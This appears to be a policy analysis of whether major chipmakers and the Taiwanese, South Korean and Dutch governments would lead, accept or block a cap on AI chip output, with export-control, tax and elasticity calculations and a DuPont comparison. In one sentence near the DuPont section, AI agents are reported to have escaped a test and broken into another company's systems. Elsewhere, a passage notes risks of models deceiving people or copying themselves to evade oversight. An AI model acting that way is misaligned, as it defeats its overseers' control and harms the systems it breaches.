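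A company or government listed as having "no known position" may still have stated one. For example, a minister may have answered a question about output limits in parliament or in a local interview. A company's view is not a reliable guide to its government's, since the Dutch cabinet and ASML have disagreed about China for years.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but sending a restricted accelerator from there to China without permission is not in itself a crime under Taiwanese law. According to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report from early June, officials can warn sellers about American rules, but prosecutors have to find a breach of another Taiwanese law. In May 2026, the authorities made their first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers, on charges of falsifying documents.

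Bloomberg's sources described a plan to close this gap as part of trade talks with the United States. Taiwan had already blacklisted Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, so Taiwanese firms needed permission to deal with them. The new controls would cover every customer in China and would probably apply to AI chips above a set level of processing power, as the American controls do. Officials had not yet decided how closely to follow American policy.

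Taiwan's leaders had already shown some discomfort about restricting an industry that has made their stock market the world's fifth largest. In 2025 they curbed chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's de facto embassy, but reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors. Taiwan's leaders also worried about Beijing, which had accused the ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States over the 2025 blacklist.

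These worries are about trade and diplomacy, not whether AI is dangerous. A cap would hurt the same industry, but it would be harder to call a weapon if it applied to every country.

The plan has moved slowly since June. The economy ministry responded to the Bloomberg report on 9 June and published an updated list of foreign entities subject to export controls, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制* (2026). Liberty Times' *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實* (2026) reports that in October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed that AI servers and advanced chips would be added to the list of controlled goods but gave no start date. Offenders could face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

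Kung said some of Taiwan's measures would "correspond to American ones" because Taiwan had made commitments in the trade agreement it signed with the United States earlier in 2026. In that deal, the United States cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%, partly in exchange for investment in the American technology industry.

*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that in November the ministry was planning to align its rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule. That would presumably make it an offence in Taiwan to ship goods that the United States already restricts. But *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that on 6 December the ministry was still "reviewing supporting measures" and would not describe them. Six months after the plan became public, a minister has committed to the controls, but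 Taiwan has not introduced them.

Taiwan is accepting a limit on some chip sales in return for lower tariffs and American goodwill, and it might well relax the limit if the United States relaxed its own. The plan is good evidence of American influence on the Taiwanese government, but weak evidence of how seriously that government takes AI risk.

TSMC has said much less. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), the company said in November that it was aware of the new American rules and would comply where applicable. The statement did not cover Taiwan's own plan. The newspaper's sources said TSMC would halt some Chinese orders for chips of 16 nanometres or finer until the customers obtained US licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging.

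If those sources are right, TSMC is already turning away orders that Taiwanese law still allows. The planned controls would probably affect TSMC less than the traders and assemblers who handle finished Nvidia servers, because the smuggling cases involve servers, which TSMC does not sell. The government is stricter than TSMC in what it proposes, but the proposal would block few TSMC sales that American law has not already stopped, so I would call this a difference of emphasis.

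TSMC and the Taiwanese government could more easily conflict over where the company builds. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, but in late 2025 Taiwanese officials described a rule that lets chipmakers use a technology abroad only if it is at least two generations behind the most advanced one in Taiwan. The rule lets officials overrule commercial decisions about advanced chips on security grounds, though it does not limit total production.

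The two sides can also settle disagreements in private. Taiwan's National Development Fund owns about 6% of TSMC and has a seat on its board, which Kung held before he became economy minister. The lack of public disagreement is therefore weak evidence that they agree.

Taiwan's legislature passed an Artificial Intelligence Basic Act in December 2025. The act lists principles such as safety, transparency and accountability, and requires officials to develop a system for classifying AI risks. It sets no penalties, so its effect depends on the rules that ministries write later. TSMC has no known position on the law, possibly because it makes chips for AI developers and does not compete with them.

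### South Korea

South Korea's government and chip companies have publicly promoted the same plans. SK and Samsung announced their June investments at a briefing in the presidential compound. A month later President Lee Jae-myung attended an AI summit in San Francisco where the chairmen of both groups spoke.

Chey Tae-won argued at that summit that South Korea should become an "AI-native" country in which everyone uses AI agents, according to *최태원 "한국을 AI 네이티브 국가로···글로벌 테스트베드 육성"* (유선희, 2026). He wanted the country to have cheaper AI and more data centres, and to serve as a testing ground for the world. Samsung signed an agreement with Broadcom at the summit, reportedly worth 290 trillion won (about $200 billion), covering memory and foundry work. Lee Jae-yong was also due to discuss memory and chip manufacturing with Sam Altman at OpenAI's headquarters, seven weeks before Altman supported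 a slower pace of AI development.

The South Korean government is a customer as well as a sponsor. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 accelerators to South Korea, about 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. An output cap would therefore restrict both the accelerators the government wants to buy and the memory South Korean companies want to sell.

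South Korea's AI Basic Act, one of the few binding national AI laws, took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers have special safety duties if they used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model and it meets some further conditions. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

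Enforcement of the Korean law is weak. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $23,000), roughly what SK Hynix earned every three seconds in its latest quarter, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The EU can fine a general-purpose model's developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It also presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of Korea's training compute threshold.

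Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix has a known position on the Korean law. The AI models on Samsung's phones are far too small to trigger the law's special duties, and the law does not cover memory chips. The government has accepted an authority that can order a developer to correct a violation, and Samsung's voluntary promises include no such authority. This difference is not evidence that Samsung and the government disagree, because Samsung would not be the developer receiving the order.

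South Korea's government has been much more explicit than Samsung about severe AI risks. On 22 May 2024, at the end of the Seoul summit, South Korea signed a ministerial statement with 26 other countries and the EU. Ministers recognised that severe risks could come from models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission, and agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. Samsung's chairman had spoken only of misuse the day before, and the company's safety framework still has no thresholds.

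The same government has recognised the danger, but giving up revenue to prevent it is harder, and it now backs a plan for Samsung and SK Hynix to double their memory capacity in five years. The two positions are consistent if the government thinks testing and incident reports are enough. It would have to change that view before a cap made sense, because its law regulates finished models and their developers, not the amount of computing power available to them.

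The South Korean government has mostly supported Samsung and SK Hynix on China, for example by defending their Chinese plants to the US government. It does require companies to get its approval before transferring their most advanced chip technology abroad, but that rule also protects Samsung and SK Hynix from CXMT, a Chinese competitor.

Samsung has gone further than Korean law requires because of an American rule. It reportedly told Chinese customers in November that it would suspend some shipments until they had US licences. The customers affected include Baidu's chip business, Kunlun, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. Samsung did not stop all shipments, and the amount it suspended is unconfirmed. An industry source quoted there expected Washington to license ordinary phone chips but feared that the delay would disrupt production.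 Samsung's compliance does not show how the South Korean government regards the American rule.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch government agrees with ASML that Europe needs a stronger technology industry. In early September 2026 Prime Minister Rob Jetten received President Emmanuel Macron of France at ASML. The Hague Insider's *Jetten and Macron at ASML* (2026) reports that both leaders argued Europe must build its own technology champions faster, because prosperity, geopolitical influence and even military power increasingly depend on technological leadership. Fouquet and six other chief executives made a similar argument in May. Jetten spoke ten days before Amodei published his essay, so he was not replying to it.

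The Dutch state has also funded this ambition. In March 2024, when ASML was openly considering expanding abroad, an earlier cabinet promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, education and the electricity grid, mostly around Eindhoven. In 2025 the Netherlands organised a coalition of EU countries that called for a second Chips Act. Fouquet later objected to parts of the draft, but the cabinet may have had doubts about the same parts.

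The cabinet and ASML also both oppose the MATCH Act. The cabinet mainly objects to American coercion, while ASML argues that cutting off China would speed up Chinese toolmaking.

Those reasons could lead the Dutch cabinet and ASML to opposite positions if circumstances changed. If the Netherlands, Japan and the United States negotiated the same restrictions as equals, the cabinet would lose its main objection, but ASML would still have all of its own. The government and the company have disagreed before. Dutch governments imposed licensing on ASML's machines from 2019 onwards, although the company wanted to keep selling. For now, their shared opposition to Washington hides this difference.

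The Dutch government's and ASML's positions on the EU AI Act are harder to compare. The ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text in February 2024, when the Netherlands had a different cabinet. Fouquet reportedly wants the EU to scrap or revamp the law. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, but that decision does not show what Jetten's ministers argued for in the negotiations.

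If the Dutch government supported delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, its position on those rules is close to what ASML and the other signatories asked for in their July 2025 letter, but much further from it if the government resisted the delay. Either way, the Netherlands has to apply the law as it stands and cannot exempt ASML.

The Dutch government has also acknowledged dangers that neither of Fouquet's public appeals mentions. The Netherlands joined other countries in signing the Seoul ministerial statement on models evading human oversight. ASML's admission that it is "aware of potential risks" is much vaguer. However, the Seoul statement did not require any country to restrict chips or equipment, and a minister could sign it without expecting it to affect lithography.

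The nearest Dutch precedent on total output is the case of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. In September 2025 the economy minister used a 1952 law to take power over the company's major decisions, because he feared that its technology and production would leave Europe. Beijing then blocked exports of Nexperia chips from China, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The minister suspended the order in November after talks with the Chinese authorities.

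The Nexperia case shows that a Dutch government will override a chip company's management when it thinks supply is at risk. But it did so to keep chips available, and a cap would restrict supply. Nexperia is also much smaller than ASML, and the Netherlands depends on ASML for far more jobs, tax revenue and influence abroad.

### How governments answered the slowdown call

*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, within days of Amodei's essay of 12 September, European governments said halting AI was not an option. This description is too general to show what the Dutch cabinet said, if anything.

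Refusing to halt AI development is also an odd answer to Amodei, who had written that pacing did not mean halting. A government could refuse a halt and still support outside evaluators, common safety standards or limits on the rate of progress. It could even accept a cap on chip output without contradicting itself, since developers could keep their existing chips and buy new ones up to the quota. But a government that rejects a halt because it fears falling behind would probably dislike a cap for the same reason.

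The replies from the two largest AI powers were more hostile. Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that would benefit China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment. Negotiators working on a cap would face even stronger suspicion, because a quota specifies how much each country gives up.

It is unclear whether the governments of Taiwan or South Korea answered Amodei. An economist in Taipei found the AI leaders' fears not unreasonable, and a Korea University professor wrote about the need for a slower pace, but neither was speaking for their government.

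All three governments had practical reasons to avoid contradicting Trump that autumn. Taiwan was working out export controls it had promised him in a trade deal, and South Korea's memory makers needed annual American licences to supply their Chinese plants. The Dutch were trying to persuade Congress to soften a bill that could cost ASML billions.

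## Could the companies lead or block a cap?

Only governments can sign a treaty on chip output, but the four companies could do a lot to help or hinder one. A company could lead by asking for a cap and helping officials design it. It could go along with a cap by staying out of the debate and obeying the result. Or it could block one by persuading its government to refuse, or to sign something too weak to matter. Its choice would depend heavily on whether it expected to earn more or less under the cap.

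### Who would profit from scarcity

Under a cap, the companies would sell fewer chips at higher prices. Whether their revenue rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity buyers want divided by the percentage change in price. At an elasticity of -0.5, a 1% price rise reduces purchases by about 0.5%, so revenue rises. At -2, the same price rise reduces purchases by about 2%, so revenue falls.

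Suppose, for illustration, that chipmakers would have produced 130 units of accelerators next year and a cap holds them to 100. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, the quantity sold is proportional to the price raised to the power *e*. The capped price divided by the uncapped price is therefore (100/130)<sup>1/*e*</sup>.

When *e* is -0.5, the exponent 1/*e* is -2. Since 100/130 is 0.769, the price is 0.769<sup>-2</sup>, or 1.69 times what it would have been. Revenue is price times quantity, so it is 1.69 × 0.769, or 1.30 times what it would have been.

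| Elasticity | Price compared with no cap | Revenue compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 69% higher | 30% higher |
| -1 | 30% higher | Unchanged |
| -2 | 14% higher | 12% lower |

Nobody knows which row fits accelerators, but recent memory prices seem to support the first. *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026) reports that the contract price of a common DRAM chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November, and that South Korea now earns more from the same quantity of chips. But demand was growing throughout those months, so the prices do not show how many buyers would stop buying if supply alone were cut.

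In the first year of a cap, -0.5 seems more plausible than -2, because cloud companies with half-built data centres need chips to fill them. Over several years they could cancel projects or get more out of each chip. Some already have trouble raising money. *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market* (Choi, 2026) reports that yields on the bonds of CoreWeave, an AI cloud company that borrows to build data centres, passed 15% in October. A customer in that position may not be able to pay 69% more for chips.

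### How the companies would share the gain

The price in the example is for a finished accelerator, and every company that contributes to one would compete for the extra money. Most of it would probably go to whoever held the quotas. Two caps with the same effect on AI could therefore have opposite effects on SK Hynix, depending on which product they limited. If governments limited HBM and gave SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron a share each, the three could charge more for every stack. If governments limited finished accelerators instead, the memory makers could have more HBM capacity than the industry was allowed to use, and might cut their prices to win orders.

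Even a quota on HBM would cost the memory makers money. They could use the spare wafers for ordinary DRAM, but the extra supply would lower the price of a product that now also earns them a great deal. Samsung's phone business would at least benefit from cheaper memory, but SK Hynix doesn't have one.

TSMC would gain less if it held its prices down, as Wei's remarks about customers' trust suggest it might. In the example, its revenue from accelerators would fall by 23% however elastic demand is, and Nvidia or the cloud companies would keep the higher margin. TSMC would have to raise its prices by 30% to earn the same revenue as without a cap. However, Wei was talking about an ordinary shortage, and he might be more willing to raise prices if a treaty stopped TSMC from selling more.

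ASML would lose the most relative to its size. Suppose each unit of annual output requires one machine and chipmakers replace five worn-out machines a year. Without a cap, they would buy 35 machines a year, 30 of them to expand output. With a cap, they would buy only the five replacements, a fall of 86%. ASML could not make up for this by charging more, because its customers would have little reason to expand.

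ASML's actual loss would be much smaller, because it also sells machines for making phone chips and ordinary memory. Servicing and upgrading installed machines also brings in roughly a quarter of its revenue. But much of its recent growth comes from AI. When ASML raised its forecast in July, it expected to benefit even more than before from technology companies' spending on AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML verhoogt financiële verwachtingen na sterk tweede kwartaal* (2026).

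### Losses outside the example

The example leaves out the cost of idle new plants. A company would have to pay that cost out of whatever it gained from higher prices, unless it could use the plants to make other products.

The example also assumes that every producer obeys the cap. Suppose the elasticity is -0.5 and a company outside the agreement makes ten units. World supply is then 110 units, the price is only 40% higher than without a cap, and the companies under the cap earn 7% more revenue instead of 30%. If the outsider makes 20 units, their revenue is 10% lower than with no cap. For now, CXMT and SMIC could not produce that many competitive chips, but high prices would help them pay for the attempt.

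Companies would also worry that governments might tighten the cap later. The formula can't reliably estimate this risk. At -0.5, it implies that a cap of 50 units would raise revenue by 160%, which is absurd, because at some price customers would abandon their projects. Once a company has accepted licences and inspectors, it also has less power to resist the next reduction. A company would therefore find it easier to accept a cap with a fixed level and an end date than one that officials could lower every year.

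### The companies' weight at home

A government will listen to a company that pays for much of its budget or supports its stock market. South Korea's memory makers have the most influence by this measure. Chips made up $62.98 billion, or 51.8%, of the country's exports in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. That total includes ordinary memory and other companies' products, so only part of it depends on AI accelerators.

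Choi reports that Samsung and SK Hynix made up nearly half the value of the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, in late November, down from a peak of 59%. The index had fallen by about 47% since June, and by industry estimates the two companies accounted for nearly 70% of the lost value. A president who proposed limiting their sales after such a crash would alarm millions of small investors.

But the same dependence gives South Korea a reason to want other industries. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) reports that the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, promised to develop sources of growth beyond semiconductors. A cap on HBM might also do little harm to South Korea's export earnings if prices rose enough.

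TSMC contributes more to Taiwan's public finances than any other company. 許 (2026), in *台積電穩坐「繳稅王」貢獻國庫2000億 鴻海、廣達追不上*, estimates that it owed close to NT$200 billion in corporate income tax this year, about ten times as much as the next company, Hon Hai. All companies paid a total of NT$707.9 billion when they filed their returns, which would make TSMC's share about 28%. The true share may be lower because that total excludes payments companies made before filing. The estimate of TSMC's tax relies on published accounts because tax offices keep individual returns secret.

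Wei said in June that TSMC contributes 25% of tax revenue and uses almost 10% of Taiwan's electricity, according to CNA's *魏哲家：台積電貢獻25%稅收 對社會責任仍要加大* (2026). He presumably meant 25% of corporate income tax, because 25% of all tax revenue would be several times 許's estimate.

TSMC also made up roughly 40% of the Taiwanese stock market's total value in 2025. When its shares rose by the daily limit of 10% on 31 July 2026, the main index had its largest ever one-day gain in points, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiex posts record one-day point gain as TSMC hits 10% limit* (2026) reported. By September the market was the fourth largest in the world, up from fifth in June, according to Focus Taiwan's *As Taiex hits new high, Taiwan stock market ranks global No. 4* (2026).

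ASML is a smaller part of a more varied economy. Economists at the Dutch bank ING expect it to contribute 1.6% of Dutch output in 2026, or 2.2% including its suppliers and investment, according to IO+'s *ASML zet Nederland voorop in Europese techrace, zegt ING* (2026). They compare ASML with Nokia, which produced almost 4% of Finland's output around 2000 and 0.5% by 2011. Finland's wider economy suffered for years. The economists don't think the Netherlands is as exposed, but someone would certainly raise Nokia's decline with a Dutch minister considering a cap on machines.

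ASML looks more important by other measures. *Sustaining High-Tech Leadership in a Fragmenting World* (Budina, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, attributes about 60% of the market value of listed Dutch high-tech companies to an equipment maker that is evidently ASML. The company also played an important part in the Netherlands' unexpectedly strong growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to Engineers Online's *ASML stuwt Nederlandse economie, beurscijfers minder rooskleurig* (2026). The Dutch chip industry as a whole employs more than 43,000 people, almost twice as many as in 2019, according to provisional official figures in Gore-Langton (2026), *Dutch chip industry turnover doubles to €46bn in six years*.

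The Dutch cabinet also values ASML as a source of power abroad. Omroep Brabant's *Kabinet benadrukt 'geopolitieke sleutelpositie' ASML in Miljoenennota* (2026) reports that the cabinet's budget memorandum of 15 September 2026 described the company as holding a "geopolitical key position", because countries outside the EU would suffer if they could no longer do business with ASML. A cap enforced through ASML's deliveries would give the Netherlands a central role in a major treaty. It would also put that power under international rules, which the cabinet might not want.

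### State shareholdings

The Taiwanese government's National Development Fund helped found TSMC in 1987 and still owns about 6% of it. Wang reports that TSMC will pay a dividend of at least NT$24 a share this year, which would bring the fund almost NT$40 billion. TSMC pays the government much more in tax, but both sums depend on its profits, so the government would lose money if a cap reduced them. The fund's stake and board seat do not let officials give TSMC orders.

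South Korea's National Pension Service has in recent years owned roughly 7% or 8% of both Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. It is supposed to invest for pensioners, not carry out government policy, and a former minister went to prison for pressing it to support a 2015 merger of two other Samsung companies. Its managers would therefore be reluctant to vote for a cap that lowered the value of its shares just because the president wanted one. Ordinary voters would also have a stake in the companies' profits, because the fund that invests for their pensions would lose money if the shares fell.

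The Dutch state has no comparable holding in ASML, so it could restrict the company without reducing the value of shares it owns. It does still benefit from ASML's taxes and jobs.

### Knowledge, threats to leave and customers

The companies have information that officials would need to design a workable cap. TSMC, for example, knows how many good processors it gets from each wafer and how quickly it could switch a production line to phone chips. A company that wanted to block a cap could overstate the damage it would do or propose a definition that the company's next product would escape. Officials could check some of these claims with rivals, toolmakers and former employees, but they would still depend on the industry for details. A cap would therefore be much easier to design if even one of the four companies helped.

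Van Gerven says ASML has already used the possibility of moving abroad to pressure the Dutch authorities into their support package for the Eindhoven region. But ASML began building its new campus there in September 2026, according to NPO Radio 1's *Hoe belangrijk is ASML voor Nederland?*, so another threat to leave would be less believable.

A company could not escape a worldwide cap by moving, so the threat to move would be most useful against a cap that only a few countries adopted. If Taiwan limited production and the United States did not, TSMC could put more of its next factories in Arizona. Budina and colleagues list foreign subsidies, faster permits and cheaper energy among the reasons Dutch high-tech companies might move production. A cap that applied only in Europe would give them another reason.

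Customers would be valuable allies for a company that opposed a cap. The largest are American, richer than most of their suppliers, and able to lobby Washington directly. ASML would be their natural partner, because they want more chips and ASML earns money when chipmakers expand. The memory makers' interests are less clear. If a cap raised HBM prices, SK Hynix would gain at its customers' expense. It would have to choose between the extra profit and the goodwill of companies with which it has signed five-year contracts.

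### What governments can do

A determined government can overrule these companies, as the Dutch government did when it restricted ASML's exports over the company's objections. A government can refuse an export licence under existing law, but limiting production for all buyers would probably require new legislation, which would give the companies months or years to argue for changes.

Governments could slow expansion sooner through ordinary permits. TSMC cannot run new factories without more electricity, and a state-owned company supplies most of Taiwan's. In the Netherlands, an industrial building permit takes 20 to 39 months, including appeals, according to Budina and colleagues. Officials who wanted fewer chips could stop giving chip factories priority, but this would be a crude way to limit AI because it would also affect phone chips.

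The United States has leverage over both the companies and their governments. It controls American technology in the companies' factories and machines, and Taiwan depends on it for weapons. In November it bought $26.2 billion of South Korea's exports, more than a fifth of the total, according to figures in The Korea Times. Budina and colleagues find that the United States is the largest source of trade risk for Dutch machinery makers, as both a supplier and a market.

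The Dutch parliament has written to its counterparts in Washington about ASML, according to Studio040's *In het oog van de storm groeit ASML vrolijk verder*, but a letter cannot protect ASML from American law. If the United States wanted a cap, the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could not easily refuse it, whatever their chip companies thought.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

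Industries sometimes accept limits on their own products. The best-known example is DuPont, an American chemical company that was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It opposed restrictions for more than a decade, then supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFC production to protect the ozone layer.

DuPont's early promises were a poor guide to what it would do. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, the company pledged to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat. It also helped pay for research and urged the government to wait two or three years for the results (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). DuPont later said it had expected any damage to be gradual and thought there was time to settle the science first.

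Consumers and regulators did not wait. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large household-products company, announced it would stop using CFCs in spray cans. Other companies followed, and the US government then banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans. European CFC producers kept selling to European spray-can makers, while American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. This left DuPont with too many factories and thin profits.

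DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete with ordinary CFCs. When the threat of wider regulation faded in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped funding research into them. It had also helped organise an industry group to fight further rules.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year two DuPont scientists tested the effects of continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The company concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed, in effect endorsing a cap on output. DuPont's lobbyists also believed that strict American rules were coming unless industry acted, and a worldwide limit would at least bind its European rivals.

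Managers also saw a way to make money. They expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and the chemistry was difficult enough to keep out many competitors. Only government limits could create that market, because customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs. The gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so manufacturers could absorb the increase. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty, and that in 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of an opportunity for a "billion-pound market".

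DuPont still bargained over the terms. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while American regulators wanted ten. DuPont eventually supported the Montreal Protocol's original target of halving production by about 2000. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) argues that the chemical industry helped make the treaty a success once it supported binding rules.

The chip companies have no substitute for accelerators to sell, whereas DuPont could replace one refrigerant with a more profitable one. Under a cap, SK Hynix could only charge more for the same memory. Governments might create a substitute by exempting chips with a built-in safeguard, such as one that reports how customers use the chip or prevents its use in large training runs. A company that could make such chips when its rivals could not would then have the same reason to support a cap that DuPont had. But engineers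 would first have to show that customers could not defeat the safeguard.

DuPont also had much less to lose. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and earned little profit, whereas SK Hynix's operating profit was recently 80% of its revenue. Accelerators are one of the largest costs of an AI data centre, so its owner would resist a price rise that a refrigerator maker could tolerate. Scientists could also measure the ozone hole, and newspapers could show it to readers. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, but governments did not respond with anything like the Montreal Protocol.

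DuPont changed its position when it expected regulation anyway and preferred a worldwide rule to a national one. Chip companies might still do the same if a serious accident made some limit look inevitable. DuPont had also helped create a reliable system for reporting CFC production, and its scientists later used it to see that output was growing again. Chip companies could agree now to report HBM and accelerator production in a similar way, without supporting a cap.

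### Which way each company would go

None of the four companies is likely to lead a push for a cap at present. They are selling all or nearly all they can make, the American president opposes a slowdown, and no government is known to have proposed a cap they would have to respond to. The table lists the conditions that would most change their incentives.

| | More likely to lead | More likely to acquiesce | More likely to block |
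|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Every HBM maker gets a quota and keeps the higher prices | South Korea and the US both back the cap and the law excuses missed deliveries | Governments tax away the gain or leave CXMT out |
| Samsung | Quotas cover HBM and leave its foundry room to grow | South Korea's government wants a cap and SK Hynix faces the same limit | Quotas preserve TSMC's lead |
| TSMC | A serious accident makes its main customers ask for limits | The cap covers rival foundries and factories abroad | The cap forces it to idle factories it has just equipped |
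| ASML | Consent reopens sales to China and gives it a paid role in verification | The cap limits accelerators but not machines | The cap limits deliveries of machines |

SK Hynix has the best chance of making money from a cap, so it would probably accept one on the right terms. But it probably wouldn't ask for one, because it already profits from scarcity without a treaty. Inviting governments to set its output would also be a big risk, since they could then limit its prices too.

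Samsung would probably follow South Korea's government, as it did in Seoul in 2024, though it gave up almost nothing by signing the commitments there. It would bargain hard over how governments set the quotas, because a quota based on past sales would keep its foundry business small. Samsung is also important enough to South Korea that the government might follow the company instead.

TSMC would be more likely to accept a cap than to fight it, provided that its rivals faced the same limit. It could use some of its production lines for other chips, and it depends too much on Taiwan and the United States to defy both. But most of its revenue now comes from high-performance computing, and phone makers could not replace that demand. It may also have little need to campaign in public, because Taiwan's government owns part of the company and relies on its taxes, and so already has strong reasons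 to protect it.

ASML is the company most likely to oppose a cap, especially one on chipmaking machines. It has campaigned against rules that would cost it far less, and higher chip prices would not make up for its lost orders. But it has lost important arguments with the Dutch government, so it might only be able to delay or weaken a cap that the Netherlands and the United States both wanted. A limit on finished accelerators would not need ASML's cooperation, because inspectors could count the accelerators at the packaging plants.
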